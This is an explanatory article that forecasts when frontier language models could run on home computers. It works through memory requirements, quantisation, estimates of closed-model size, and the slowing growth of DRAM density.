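# Moore's law, memory density and when frontier AI models could run on consumer hardware

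## The question and the simple argument behind it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, have so many weights that companies run them in data centres. According to *On Device AI* (Patel and Wisdom, 2023), GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, ran on several servers costing about $250,000 each.

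Home computers can't run frontier AI models mainly because they have too little memory. Their memory has grown for decades, which suggests a simple way to forecast when a frontier model could run on one. The number of times consumer memory must double before the model fits, multiplied by the years each doubling takes, gives the wait. The hard part is choosing those numbers and deciding which model the forecast is about.

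### What happens when a model runs

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The processor predicts the next token by combining the text so far with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The program then appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation. Patel and Wisdom stress that all the weights have to travel from memory to the processor each time. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because they use only some of their weights for each token, but the selection changes from one token to the next, so the rest must stay quickly accessible.

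The memory a model's weights take up depends on how precisely the computer stores each one. Eight bits make a byte, and a billion bytes make a gigabyte. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a small model of 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes. Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits per weight, the same model fills 3.5 gigabytes. The model's total memory requirement also includes some software overhead and the KV cache, a working memory that grows with the length of the text.

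When a model serves a single user, memory bandwidth usually limits its speed more than arithmetic does. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a study of running models on ordinary processors, describes a desktop processor that can do about a trillion operations a second but receives only about 50 gigabytes a second from main memory. To stay busy, it would have to perform 20 operations on every byte that arrives. Producing a token takes just two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, so the processor performs only four operations per byte and sits idle roughly four-fifths of the time.

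Speed therefore depends on bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the processor can read from memory per second. Dividing the bandwidth by the gigabytes each token requires gives a ceiling on tokens per second. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) uses the example of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. Each token requires 140 gigabytes of weights and less than 1.4 gigabytes of KV cache and other temporary data. At the desktop's 50 gigabytes a second, each token would take almost three seconds. Patel and Wisdom estimate that someone reading at average speed wants about eight tokens a second.

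Data centres read the same weights, but they use each read for many requests at once. In one configuration of Google's PaLM model that Patel and Wisdom discuss, 64 chips process a batch of 256 requests together, so each weight that a chip loads is used for all 256. At home, each read serves only one person's requests.

There are two qualifications. First, memory limits how fast a model writes, but arithmetic is often the limit when it processes the user's prompt, because it handles all the prompt's tokens at once (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Second, faster memory doesn't always deliver its full benefit during writing. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia data-centre cards, with one user at a time. With one of these models and a short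 text, the slowest card, the L4 (300 gigabytes a second), reached about 81% of the speed that its bandwidth would allow. The fastest, the H100 (3,350 gigabytes a second), reached only 27%. Chen attributes this to the time the system spends launching many small jobs on the chip. Cutting that overhead made the H100 about 1.26 times as fast, which leaves much of the shortfall unexplained.

This matters less for home machines, because most of them have bandwidths nearer the L4's. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives figures for a MacBook Pro with a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes a second. To run a 4-bit model with 70 billion weights, the laptop has to read about 40 gigabytes per token, so its ceiling is just under 14 tokens a second. The practical limit is 8 to 12, according to the post.

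### Kinds of memory

The fast memory in nearly all computers is DRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. An ordinary desktop has DRAM modules plugged into the main board. A graphics card has its own DRAM, called VRAM, soldered close to the graphics processor. Some machines, including Apple's laptops, instead have unified memory, a single pool of DRAM that the main processor and the graphics processor share. AI accelerators in data centres use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Solid-state drives use flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and holds far more data but is slow to read.

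Ma and Patterson give ballpark figures for several of these. The last column here is simple division, for the 14-gigabyte model above.

| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Time to read 14 GB once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.009 seconds |
| One DDR5 module (ordinary DRAM) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.27 seconds |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 3.5 seconds |

A home computer may well have room for a very large model on its drive, but reading the model from there is slow. *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on running models on small devices, estimates the time per token as the time to read from DRAM plus the time to read whatever didn't fit there from storage. If just 2 gigabytes of a 14-gigabyte model are on the flash card, they add half a second per token, about twice as long as reading the entire model from a DDR5 module would take. The forecast therefore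 counts fast memory and leaves out the drive.

### What Moore's law was about

The expectation that computer memory will keep doubling owes a lot to Moore's law, which people quote in several versions, most of them broader than the original. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) describes the number of components on a chip at which each component costs least. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the packaging, but beyond some number too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest point was at about 50 components. Moore judged that this number had doubled roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

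Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser, which together account for a factor of 640. The total was about 65,000, so a further factor of roughly 100 had to come from cleverer design that wasted less of the chip. He thought this last source could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The most complex chip on his 1975 chart was a memory chip with a capacity of 16,384 bits.

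The looser version is that computers double in power every two years. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* mentions a similar version, in which "capability" doubles, and attributes the two-year rate to the original statement, though that rate dates from 1975. The distinction matters because the quantities no longer improve together. According to the magazine Asterisk, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, but clock speeds have been flat since 2004 and the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. The claims that Moore's law still holds and that it ended over a decade ago can therefore both be right, if they refer to different quantities. Ma and Patterson report that DRAM density now grows much more slowly than it used to.

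### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in place, the forecast looks like this:

1. A frontier model needs R gigabytes of fast memory to run at a useful speed.
2. A consumer machine has C gigabytes.
3. C doubles every T years.
4. R stays the same.

After t years the machine has C × 2^(t/T) gigabytes. The model fits when that equals R, and solving for t gives

wait in years = T × log₂(R/C).

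The term log₂(R/C), the memory gap, is the number of times the machine's memory must still double. Suppose, for illustration, that the model needs 512 gigabytes and the machine has 32. The machine's memory must double four times, to 64, 128, 256 and then 512 gigabytes. The wait is 8 years if each doubling takes two years, and 16 years if each takes four.

Errors in R and C have a limited effect on the forecast because both variables enter the formula through a logarithm. If the model needs 1,024 gigabytes, twice the assumed figure, one more doubling is required, which lengthens the wait from 8 years to 10 at the faster pace. Quantisation that halves the requirement removes one doubling. But an error in T multiplies the entire wait, so the forecast depends mostly on the third premise.

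Moore's law is also relevant here, but only indirectly. Moore counted components on a chip, whereas C is the memory in a machine that people can buy. Denser chips increase C only if they make a gigabyte cheaper and manufacturers respond by adding memory instead of lowering the price or spending the money on something else. Manufacturers don't always add memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* notes that the most expensive MacBook Pro had a maximum of 128 gigabytes in both May 2024 and May 2026, despite two further generations of chips. Two years without an increase at one company don't establish a trend, but they illustrate that T depends partly on commercial decisions.

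### Which model has to fit

The fourth premise, that R stays the same, is true or false depending on what "When will frontier models run at home?" means. The question can mean at least three things, and the answers may be decades apart.

"Frontier model" can mean the particular model that leads today. Its weights won't change, so R is constant unless quantisation improves, and the formula applies as it stands. Patel and Wisdom considered this case in May 2023 and held that models on the scale of GPT-4 had no hope of running on laptops or phones, even after five more years of hardware progress.

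It can also mean today's level of capability, in whatever model provides it. In that case R falls as developers learn to get more out of fewer weights, and the wait may be short even if consumer memory doesn't grow. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, with a score of 1,275 on LM Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. A year later Google released Gemma 2 27B, which has 27 billion weights, fits on a single gaming card at 4 bits, and scores 1,286. Patel and Wisdom may have been right about models of GPT-4's size, but by this one measure its capability reached home computers within about a year. Epoch AI finds that the best models for a single gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months on average. It warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real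 use may be somewhat longer.

It can also mean the newest frontier model at the time, in which case R changes over time. Suppose R doubles every U years. The machine's memory gains 1/T doublings a year and the model's size gains 1/U, so the wait becomes log₂(R/C) divided by (1/T − 1/U). In the example above, with memory doubling every two years and model size every four, the wait goes from 8 years to 16. If both double at the same pace, the gap stays at four doublings, and if models grow faster, it widens.

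*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes a related distinction about the cost of training models. As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect). The same improvement also lets everyone, including the developers with the most money, reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). By the time small developers reach the level the large ones had, the large ones have moved beyond it. The same could well be true as home computers gain memory.

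### Closed models, and why people ask

The formula can't predict when a closed model will run on consumer hardware, because the developer keeps the weights private and typically sells access over the internet. Nobody else can run the model on any hardware unless the weights are leaked or stolen. At best, the formula can predict when an open-weight model of the same size, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, would fit.

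Some people ask the question because they want privacy or an assistant that works offline. In AI policy, the question matters mostly because it affects who can use released weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes releasing weights as irreversible, because the developer can't withdraw them or monitor their use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as files, and contrasts them with centrifuges, which inspectors can trace. It concludes that governance should shift towards hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to serve and adapt that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Home machines with enough fast memory would lower the hardware barrier,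 though the expertise would still be hard to acquire.

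## How much memory a frontier model needs

The forecast needs a value for R, the gigabytes a model requires. The sum behind it is short:

memory requirement = number of weights × bytes per weight + KV cache + overhead.

Epoch AI used this sum to find the largest model that fits on a gaming card. Epoch allows 0.54 bytes per weight for a typical 4-bit model, slightly more than the half byte that 4 bits occupy. It sets aside about 6.6 GiB for the KV cache, assuming a text of 8,000 tokens, one byte per cached number and a model built like Meta's Llama models. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) Another 2 GiB covers the software that drives the card and memory lost in gaps between blocks of data. Epoch counts Nvidia's RTX 4090 card, sold with 24 gigabytes, as having 22.4 GiB. Cache and overhead leave just under 14 GiB for the model itself, enough for about 27 billion weights.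 The newer RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, can hold about 40 billion.

Models near the frontier are far larger. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model has 1.05 trillion weights (Mistral, 2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 52 billion of them per token, but all of them take up memory. The weights occupy 2,100 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, about 1,050 at 8 bits, and 567 at Epoch's 0.54 bytes. Epoch's allowances for cache and overhead add only 9 gigabytes, so the weights account for nearly all the memory a model of this size needs.

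Amazon published Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion weights, at three levels of precision, so we can check this arithmetic against its file sizes. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists downloads of 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits, 1.17 terabytes at 8 bits and 626 gigabytes at 4 bits. Epoch's figure of 0.54 bytes per weight gives 594 gigabytes for the 4-bit version, which is about 5% too low. The figure is more accurate for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 117 billion weights. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives its size as 63 gigabytes, or almost exactly 0.54 bytes per weight.

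Even at 4 bits, Ergo needs data-centre hardware. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that the smallest recommended setup for the 4-bit version is four Nvidia GB300 chips, while the 16-bit version needs 16 data-centre GPUs.

### What long outputs add

Eight thousand tokens is a short text by current standards. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and all of that text goes into the KV cache. Epoch AI notes that some of these models average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache from about 6 GiB to 15 GiB. With that cache and 2 GiB of overhead, the RTX 4090 has room for only about 11 billion weights instead of 27 billion, and the RTX 5090 for about 25 billion instead of 40 billion.

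For Mistral Large 4, the same change raises the total only from 576 gigabytes to about 585. The cache could matter more later, because Epoch found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year. Another year at that rate would bring the average to 100,000 tokens, which on Epoch's assumptions would require a cache of 75 GiB.

Several of the largest models accept up to a million tokens. Scaling up Epoch's cache in proportion gives more than 800 GiB for a text of that length, well above what Mistral Large 4's weights need at 4 bits. But that figure assumes a Llama-style model, in which every layer keeps a record of every token. Developers have moved away from that design because the record gets so large. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for a Chinese open-weight model, lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that summarises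 the earlier text in a store of fixed size. Only the other 24 layers have a cache that grows with the text, so the growing part shrinks by roughly three-quarters, before any savings within those layers.

A home user with a million-token document would still need a good deal of memory for the cache, on top of the weights. In ordinary conversations with a trillion-weight model, the cache takes very little memory compared with the weights.

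### The largest open-weight models

The table below shows the results of this calculation for five of the largest open-weight models of 2026. The figures cover only the weights, at 2 bytes per weight for 16-bit precision and 0.54 bytes for 4-bit precision.

| Model | Developer | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,512 GB |
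| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 4,800 GB | 1,296 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 864 GB |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 594 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 567 GB |

The largest model needs less than three times the memory of the smallest, or about 1.4 doublings. Storing each parameter in 16 bits instead of 4 makes a bigger difference, almost two doublings. The 16-bit column is hypothetical for Kimi K3 because Moonshot released the model in a 4-bit format, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

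Reuters' *Alibaba unveils largest AI model Qwen3.8-Max as competition intensifies* says that Chinese companies publish the sizes of their open-weight models to attract developers who might build on them. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their closed models, and that more weights don't automatically make a model better.

That complicates the forecast, because the best models are mostly closed. When Mistral released Mistral Large 4, it published blind comparisons of code in which human graders preferred the model's answers to those of three leading open-weight rivals, but preferred the answers of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral's 78% of the time. The table therefore gives memory requirements for models near the frontier, and outsiders have to estimate them for models at the frontier.

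### Estimating the size of closed models

Outsiders usually estimate a closed model's size from its price and speed, which depend on how much data the company's chips have to move. But price and speed also depend on which chips the company uses and how many requests it handles together, so these estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tries to avoid these unknowns by asking closed models about obscure facts.

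The idea is that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact and must have stored it. For example, knowing that museums tend to date from after 1500 narrows a particular museum's opening year to about 500 options, but picking the right one still takes about 9 bits of information. Li relies on two earlier results for how many bits each weight can hold. Allen-Zhu and a different Li (2025) used made-up facts to show that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and Morris and colleagues (2025) put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight. If storage per weight is limited, a model that knows more obscure facts must have more weights.

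Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask when a little-known institution was founded, and 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. Li gave the questions to six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion weights up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sorted them by the smallest model that answered correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, since these were probably ambiguous. A later check for shared names removed 89 of the 1,400, leaving 1,311.

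Li estimated size from test scores rather than by dividing a count of facts by 2 or 3.6 bits, because nobody can count everything a model knows. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million weights to 1.6 trillion. Each tenfold increase in weights added about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion weights. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights, which the forecast needs, predicted the score better than the number active for each token.

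The line's shallow slope makes the size estimates imprecise. Doubling a model's size adds less than 5 points to its score, so anything else that shifts the score by 5 points doubles or halves the size estimate. Li measured the error by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of three. For a closed model, Li's 90% interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate.

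The last column here converts some of Li's intervals into memory, again at 0.54 bytes per weight.

| Closed model | Central estimate | 90% interval | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | 0.8 to 8.2 TB |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | 0.6 to 6.0 TB |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.2 TB |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 TB |
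| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion | 0.04 to 0.4 TB |

The row for Claude Opus 4.8 shows the clearest bias. Without extended reasoning, Li's estimates for four successive versions of Opus are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion weights. The later versions decline to answer far more often, and the test scores a refusal as a wrong answer, so the drop probably doesn't mean that Anthropic shrank the model by four-fifths. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

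Estimates also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. Reasoning raises DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which would increase its estimated size on Li's line about twelvefold. That is an extreme case; the average gain across 30 pairs of models was 2.3 points. Training after a model's initial learning can also shift the estimate. Li's line puts Nvidia's 70-billion-weight Nemotron at about 490 billion weights and Meta's 109-billion-weight Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion. Only two of the models used to fit the line have more than a trillion weights, so its estimate for GPT-5.5 is largely an extrapolation.

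Newer models might also be better at storing facts, in which case the test would overestimate their size. Li looked for this in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. But the confidence interval reached 0.33 points a month. At that rate, a model two years newer than its peers would score 8 points higher, and Li's line would put it at three times its real size.

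The 90% intervals don't account for all of these errors, because they come from open-weight models and can't reflect anything unusual that closed developers do. Even without the extra error, the interval for GPT-5.5 spans a factor of ten in memory, or 3.3 doublings. Li's method makes it plausible that the largest closed models are larger than the largest open-weight ones, but it can't establish by how much.

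### Whether models have grown steadily

Some of the figures for past models' sizes are guesses. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion weights, in 2020, but didn't publish GPT-4's in 2023. Epoch AI lists 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 without a source. Li's test gives that figure weak support. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, almost the same as GPT-5.1, which Li estimates has between 198 billion and 2 trillion weights. Epoch's figure is within that range, but near the top.

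If it is right, the largest known models grew about tenfold in under three years, doubling roughly every ten months. Growth then seems to have stalled. Li's central estimates for the 2025 models GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 are close to 2 trillion parameters, and the estimate doesn't jump until GPT-5.5 in 2026, at 4.7 trillion. Going from 1.8 trillion to 4.7 trillion in about three years means doubling about every two years. But the interval for GPT-5.5 is wide enough to allow anything from no growth since GPT-4 to a doubling every year.

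The sizes of open-weight models are published, so their history is more certain, though their growth has been no steadier. Mistral (2025) announced Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion weights, in December 2025. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* relays Moonshot's explanation that the largest open models had stayed at around a trillion weights because developers were focusing on reinforcement learning, which trains a model to reason for longer. Kimi K3 exceeded that size in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. Mistral Large 4 followed three months later with just over a third as many.

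The jump in 2026 also came partly from a change in which models companies were willing to release. Alibaba used to release the weights of its smaller Qwen models but keep the larger Max versions closed. Qwen3.8, released on 13 August 2026, is its first open-weight Max-sized model, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技. The largest open-weight model can therefore double in size even if no one has built a larger model than before.

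None of this evidence gives a reliable growth rate for R. A forecast for the newest frontier model has to allow for anything from no growth in size to a doubling every year. Yearly doubling would outpace almost any plausible growth in the memory of home computers.

### How quantisation works

Quantisation is the only way to shrink R without changing the model. The usual procedure divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each block separately. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.70, −0.23, 0.08 and −0.41. Four bits can represent 16 codes, so the program might use the whole numbers from −7 to 7. It chooses a step size of 0.1 so that the largest weight becomes 7, then divides each weight by the step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. The block becomes 7, −2, 1 and −4. To use the weights, the processor multiplies the codes by the step size and gets 0.7, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4,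 all within 0.03 of the original weights.

A 4-bit model needs more than half a byte per weight partly because the scale must also be stored. In MXFP4, the 4-bit format of Kimi K3 and of Ergo's default version, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the total to 0.53 bytes. Most of the remaining difference comes from parts of the model that developers keep at higher precision.

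Two bits allow only four codes. If the program uses −1, 0 and 1, the scale for the same block has to be 0.7, and the weights are restored as 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.7. Two of them have become zero and a third is off by 0.29, about ten times the largest error at 4 bits. One unusually large weight can cause similar errors even at 4 bits. If the block also contained a weight of 7.0, each step would be 1.0, and −0.23, 0.08 and −0.41 would all round to zero.

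Some parts of a model are more sensitive to this than others, so the better schemes give those parts more bits. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller sibling of V4 Pro, for example, has 284 billion weights and would take up 568 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes an 80.8-gigabyte version made by a programmer who goes by antirez, which averages just under 2.3 bits per weight. He used about 2 bits for the routed experts, which are the blocks that the model chooses among for each token and which hold most of its weights. He used 8 bits for the attention layers, the experts that every token passes through and the output layer. If the routed experts took exactly 2 bits and everything else took 8, that average would mean that less than 5% of the weights were in the 8-bit group.

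Using the extra bits for the shared layers makes sense because an error there affects every token, while an error in a routed expert affects only the tokens sent to it.

### How much quality is lost

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that dense models (which use all their weights for every token) compressed to 4 bits lose 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. It estimates a slightly larger loss for DeepSeek V4 Flash compressed to 2 bits. The post reports no tests behind either estimate, and the 2-bit one in particular is closer to an experienced user's impression than to a measurement. The post's headline score of 47 for V4 Flash is for the full-precision version on a server.

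Benchmarks with short prompts can also miss damage that appears elsewhere. A 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3 performed worse on texts longer than 64,000 tokens, according to the model card in Red Hat's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*. Mistral recalibrated the weights with Nvidia's help in September 2026, and another copy of the card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512 NVFP4*, says the new version should match the original on long texts. If it does, the problem came from how the developers had rounded the weights, not from the 4-bit format itself, though fixing it still took nine months. Compression probably also makes models lose rare facts, which a reasoning test wouldn't detect. Li cites a survey by Badhe and colleagues (2026) that lists compression after training among the causes of this loss.

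Developers now release their own flagship models in 4-bit formats, which is the best evidence that 4 bits are enough. When a model is released this way, as gpt-oss-120B was, home users run the same weights as data centres and lose no quality by comparison. Nvidia went further and did much of the initial training of its Nemotron 3 Ultra in 4 bits, so that the model could adapt to the rounding as it learned. But the machine-learning writer Raschka points out that Nvidia kept the last 16 layers and several other components at higher precision. In the released version, only the routed experts use 4 bits, while the shared experts use 8 and the attention layers 16. The compressed V4 Flash is divided in much the same way, at half the precision.

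Rounding the weights may do more harm to heavily trained models. A model trained on little text hasn't filled its weights with information, so the fine differences that rounding erases are mostly noise. Morris and colleagues found that models keep memorising until they reach their capacity, so more of those differences should carry useful information as training continues. If so, a compression method that worked on an older, lightly trained model could work less well on a newer, heavily trained one of the same size. Developers can offset this by training with the rounding in place, but a home user who compresses a finished model can't.

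### Whether there is a floor

The figures for storage per weight suggest a limit to compression, because a file can't contain more information than it has bits. If a model's weights hold 2 bits of information each, any method that stores them in 1 bit each must lose at least half of that information.

If Mistral Large 4 is full, it needs about 262 gigabytes on the lower estimate of capacity, 2 bits per weight, and about 472 on the higher estimate, 3.6 bits. Its 4-bit version takes 567 gigabytes, so further compression could save just over one doubling on the lower estimate and only about a quarter of a doubling on the higher one. DeepSeek V4 Flash has already been compressed to 80.8 gigabytes. A full model of its size would need 71 gigabytes at 2 bits per weight and 128 at 3.6. If the higher estimate is right, either V4 Flash was never full or its compressed version has lost a lot of information.

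Both explanations are possible. The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight measure how much a model can store under favourable conditions, and a very large model may not have been trained on enough text to fill that capacity, which would lower the real minimum. But the 2-bit figure covers only factual knowledge, and grammar and reasoning skills also need space, which would raise the minimum. The minimum for any actual frontier model is unknown, but 1 bit per weight looks too low for a well-trained one unless it loses much of its knowledge.

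Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the memory gap by nearly two doublings. Another two doublings would require about 1 bit per weight, so a forecast shouldn't count on them. Four bits is the reasonable default, and the 2.3 bits of the compressed V4 Flash is a fair optimistic case. At 2.3 bits, Mistral Large 4 would need about 300 gigabytes for its weights and Kimi K3 about 800, saving a little under one doubling compared with 4 bits.

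## Memory density and why its growth slowed

Compression won't close most of the memory gap, so home machines will need more memory. How quickly they get it depends heavily on density, the number of bits on each square millimetre of chip. Memory makers have traditionally cut the cost of a bit by packing more bits onto each silicon wafer. A factory can process only a limited number of wafers, so if density stops growing, memory makers will have to build more factories to produce more memory.

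### How a DRAM cell works

Every modern DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell with one transistor and one capacitor. A charged capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. The transistor is a switch. A wire called a wordline runs along each row and turns on all its transistors. Another wire, the bitline, runs down each column and carries charge to and from the capacitors.

Reading the cell is difficult because the charge is so small, about 40,000 electrons according to Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, a SemiAnalysis report. When the transistor turns on, that charge spreads along the bitline, which has about five times the cell's capacitance. Woo, Elsasser and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*, a tutorial by engineers from Rambus and Samsung, give the voltage change that results:

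signal = (cell voltage − bitline voltage) / (1 + bitline capacitance / cell capacitance).

If the cell starts half a volt above the bitline, the signal is 0.5/6, or about 83 millivolts. A circuit called a sense amplifier compares the bitline with an idle neighbour and amplifies the difference into a clear 1 or 0. This also recharges the cell, which reading has drained.

Robert Dennard of IBM invented the cell in 1967, but it was impractical until chips had sense amplifiers. Mostek combined the two in a chip that led the market by 1977, and Patel and colleagues consider the basic design unchanged since then. For nearly five decades, makers have added bits mainly by shrinking this cell. Halving its length and width fits four cells in the space of one.

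### Why shrinking became hard

A capacitor holds less charge as its plates get smaller, so DRAM makers compensated by building capacitors as tall, thin cylinders. When the smallest DRAM features were about 16 nanometres, Semiconductor Engineering reported capacitors up to 30 times as tall as they were wide. A Samsung engineer has described ratios above 100 (reported in Ohara, 2026, *「ビル100階建て相当」の超難工事! DRAM微細化が限界を超え前人未到の垂直化へ突入*). The Burj Khalifa, the world's tallest building, is about 9 times as tall as it is wide. To make the capacitors, the factory has to etch billions of holes without letting them bend or touch, then coat their walls with layers a few nanometres thick.

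Capacitance fell anyway. Choe's *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* put it below 10 femtofarads per cell in chips from around 2020 and projected that it would approach 5 or 6 in the generation now entering wide production, although makers wanted to stay above 6 or 7. In the example above, halving the cell's capacitance without changing the bitline cuts the signal from 83 to 45 millivolts. The two sides of a sense amplifier never match perfectly. The mismatch can be a few tens of millivolts, and it grows as the amplifier shrinks. If it exceeds the signal, the chip reads the wrong bit.

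Cells also leak charge, so the chip has to refresh each one, by reading and rewriting it, as often as every 32 milliseconds. A cell that starts with less charge becomes unreadable sooner. Refreshing more often would help, but Ohara points out that the processor can't use the memory during a refresh, and refreshing takes power.

Packing the cells closer together causes another problem. When a program opens one row repeatedly, electrons can drift into cells in the next row and flip their bits, a fault called row hammer. Woo and colleagues describe a related fault, row press, in which holding a row open for a long time has the same effect.

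Finally, drawing such small features is costly. Chipmakers project patterns onto the wafer with light, but the finest DRAM lines are too narrow for older machines to print directly. A Micron engineer quoted by All About Circuits describes a workaround in which the factory prints a temporary line, coats both its sides with another material and removes the original, leaving two lines of half the size. Repeating the process gives four lines, but every round adds manufacturing steps. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print finer lines directly, but Patel and colleagues found that introducing these machines at Samsung and SK hynix didn't raise density much.

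These difficulties have reduced how much memory cells shrink with each generation. TechInsights' *Micron D1α, '14 nm'! The Most Advanced Node Ever on DRAM!* reports that Micron used to shrink its cell dimensions to about 0.87 times the previous generation's, but that the factors were 0.92 and 0.90 in two generations around 2020. Since area depends on the square of length, a factor of 0.87 allows 32% more cells in the same space, while 0.92 allows only 18% more and 0.90 about 23% more.

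### What node names mean

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TrendForce gives the order of recent DRAM nodes as 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b, 1c and 1d. Micron writes the last four with Greek letters, so its 1β (1-beta) corresponds to 1b. The "1" refers loosely to features between 10 and 20 nanometres, and the letters indicate only the order of the nodes.

Chips from different companies can differ considerably even when their nodes have the same name. Choe, a chip analyst at the research firm TechInsights, found that Micron's 1x cells were the same size as Samsung's 2y cells, which belong to the older 20-nanometre class. Density also depends on the product. Samsung's 1y node held 0.237 gigabits (Gb) per square millimetre in a phone memory chip but 0.217 in a DDR5 chip for computers. A gigabit is an eighth of a gigabyte.

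It is therefore safer to divide a chip's capacity by its measured area, which includes the sense amplifiers, wiring and other circuits as well as the cells. On Samsung's 1b chip, for example, measurements by Choe (2025) in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* imply that the cells cover only about 58% of the area.

### How fast density has grown

Patel and colleagues say that DRAM density doubled every 18 months in the early decades, which is about a hundredfold per decade, but only doubled in the decade before their report. If the recent figure is right and consumer memory follows density, four more doublings would take 40 years.

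The early figure matches the growth in capacity per chip. Hitachi turned its 64-kilobit design into a product around 1980, according to IEEJ, Japan's electrical engineering institute. Samizo-AITL's *DRAM Cell Technology Evolution by Generation (1M–256M)*, a teaching site, dates 64-megabit chips to 1994–1996. Capacity therefore doubled ten times in about 15 years. Some of this growth probably came from larger chips, as it had in Moore's 1975 breakdown, so density may have doubled more slowly. The Hitachi chip measured 25.8 square millimetres and held about 2,500 bits per square millimetre, while Samsung's 1b chip holds about 470 million. Over the four decades between them, density doubled every two and a half years on average.

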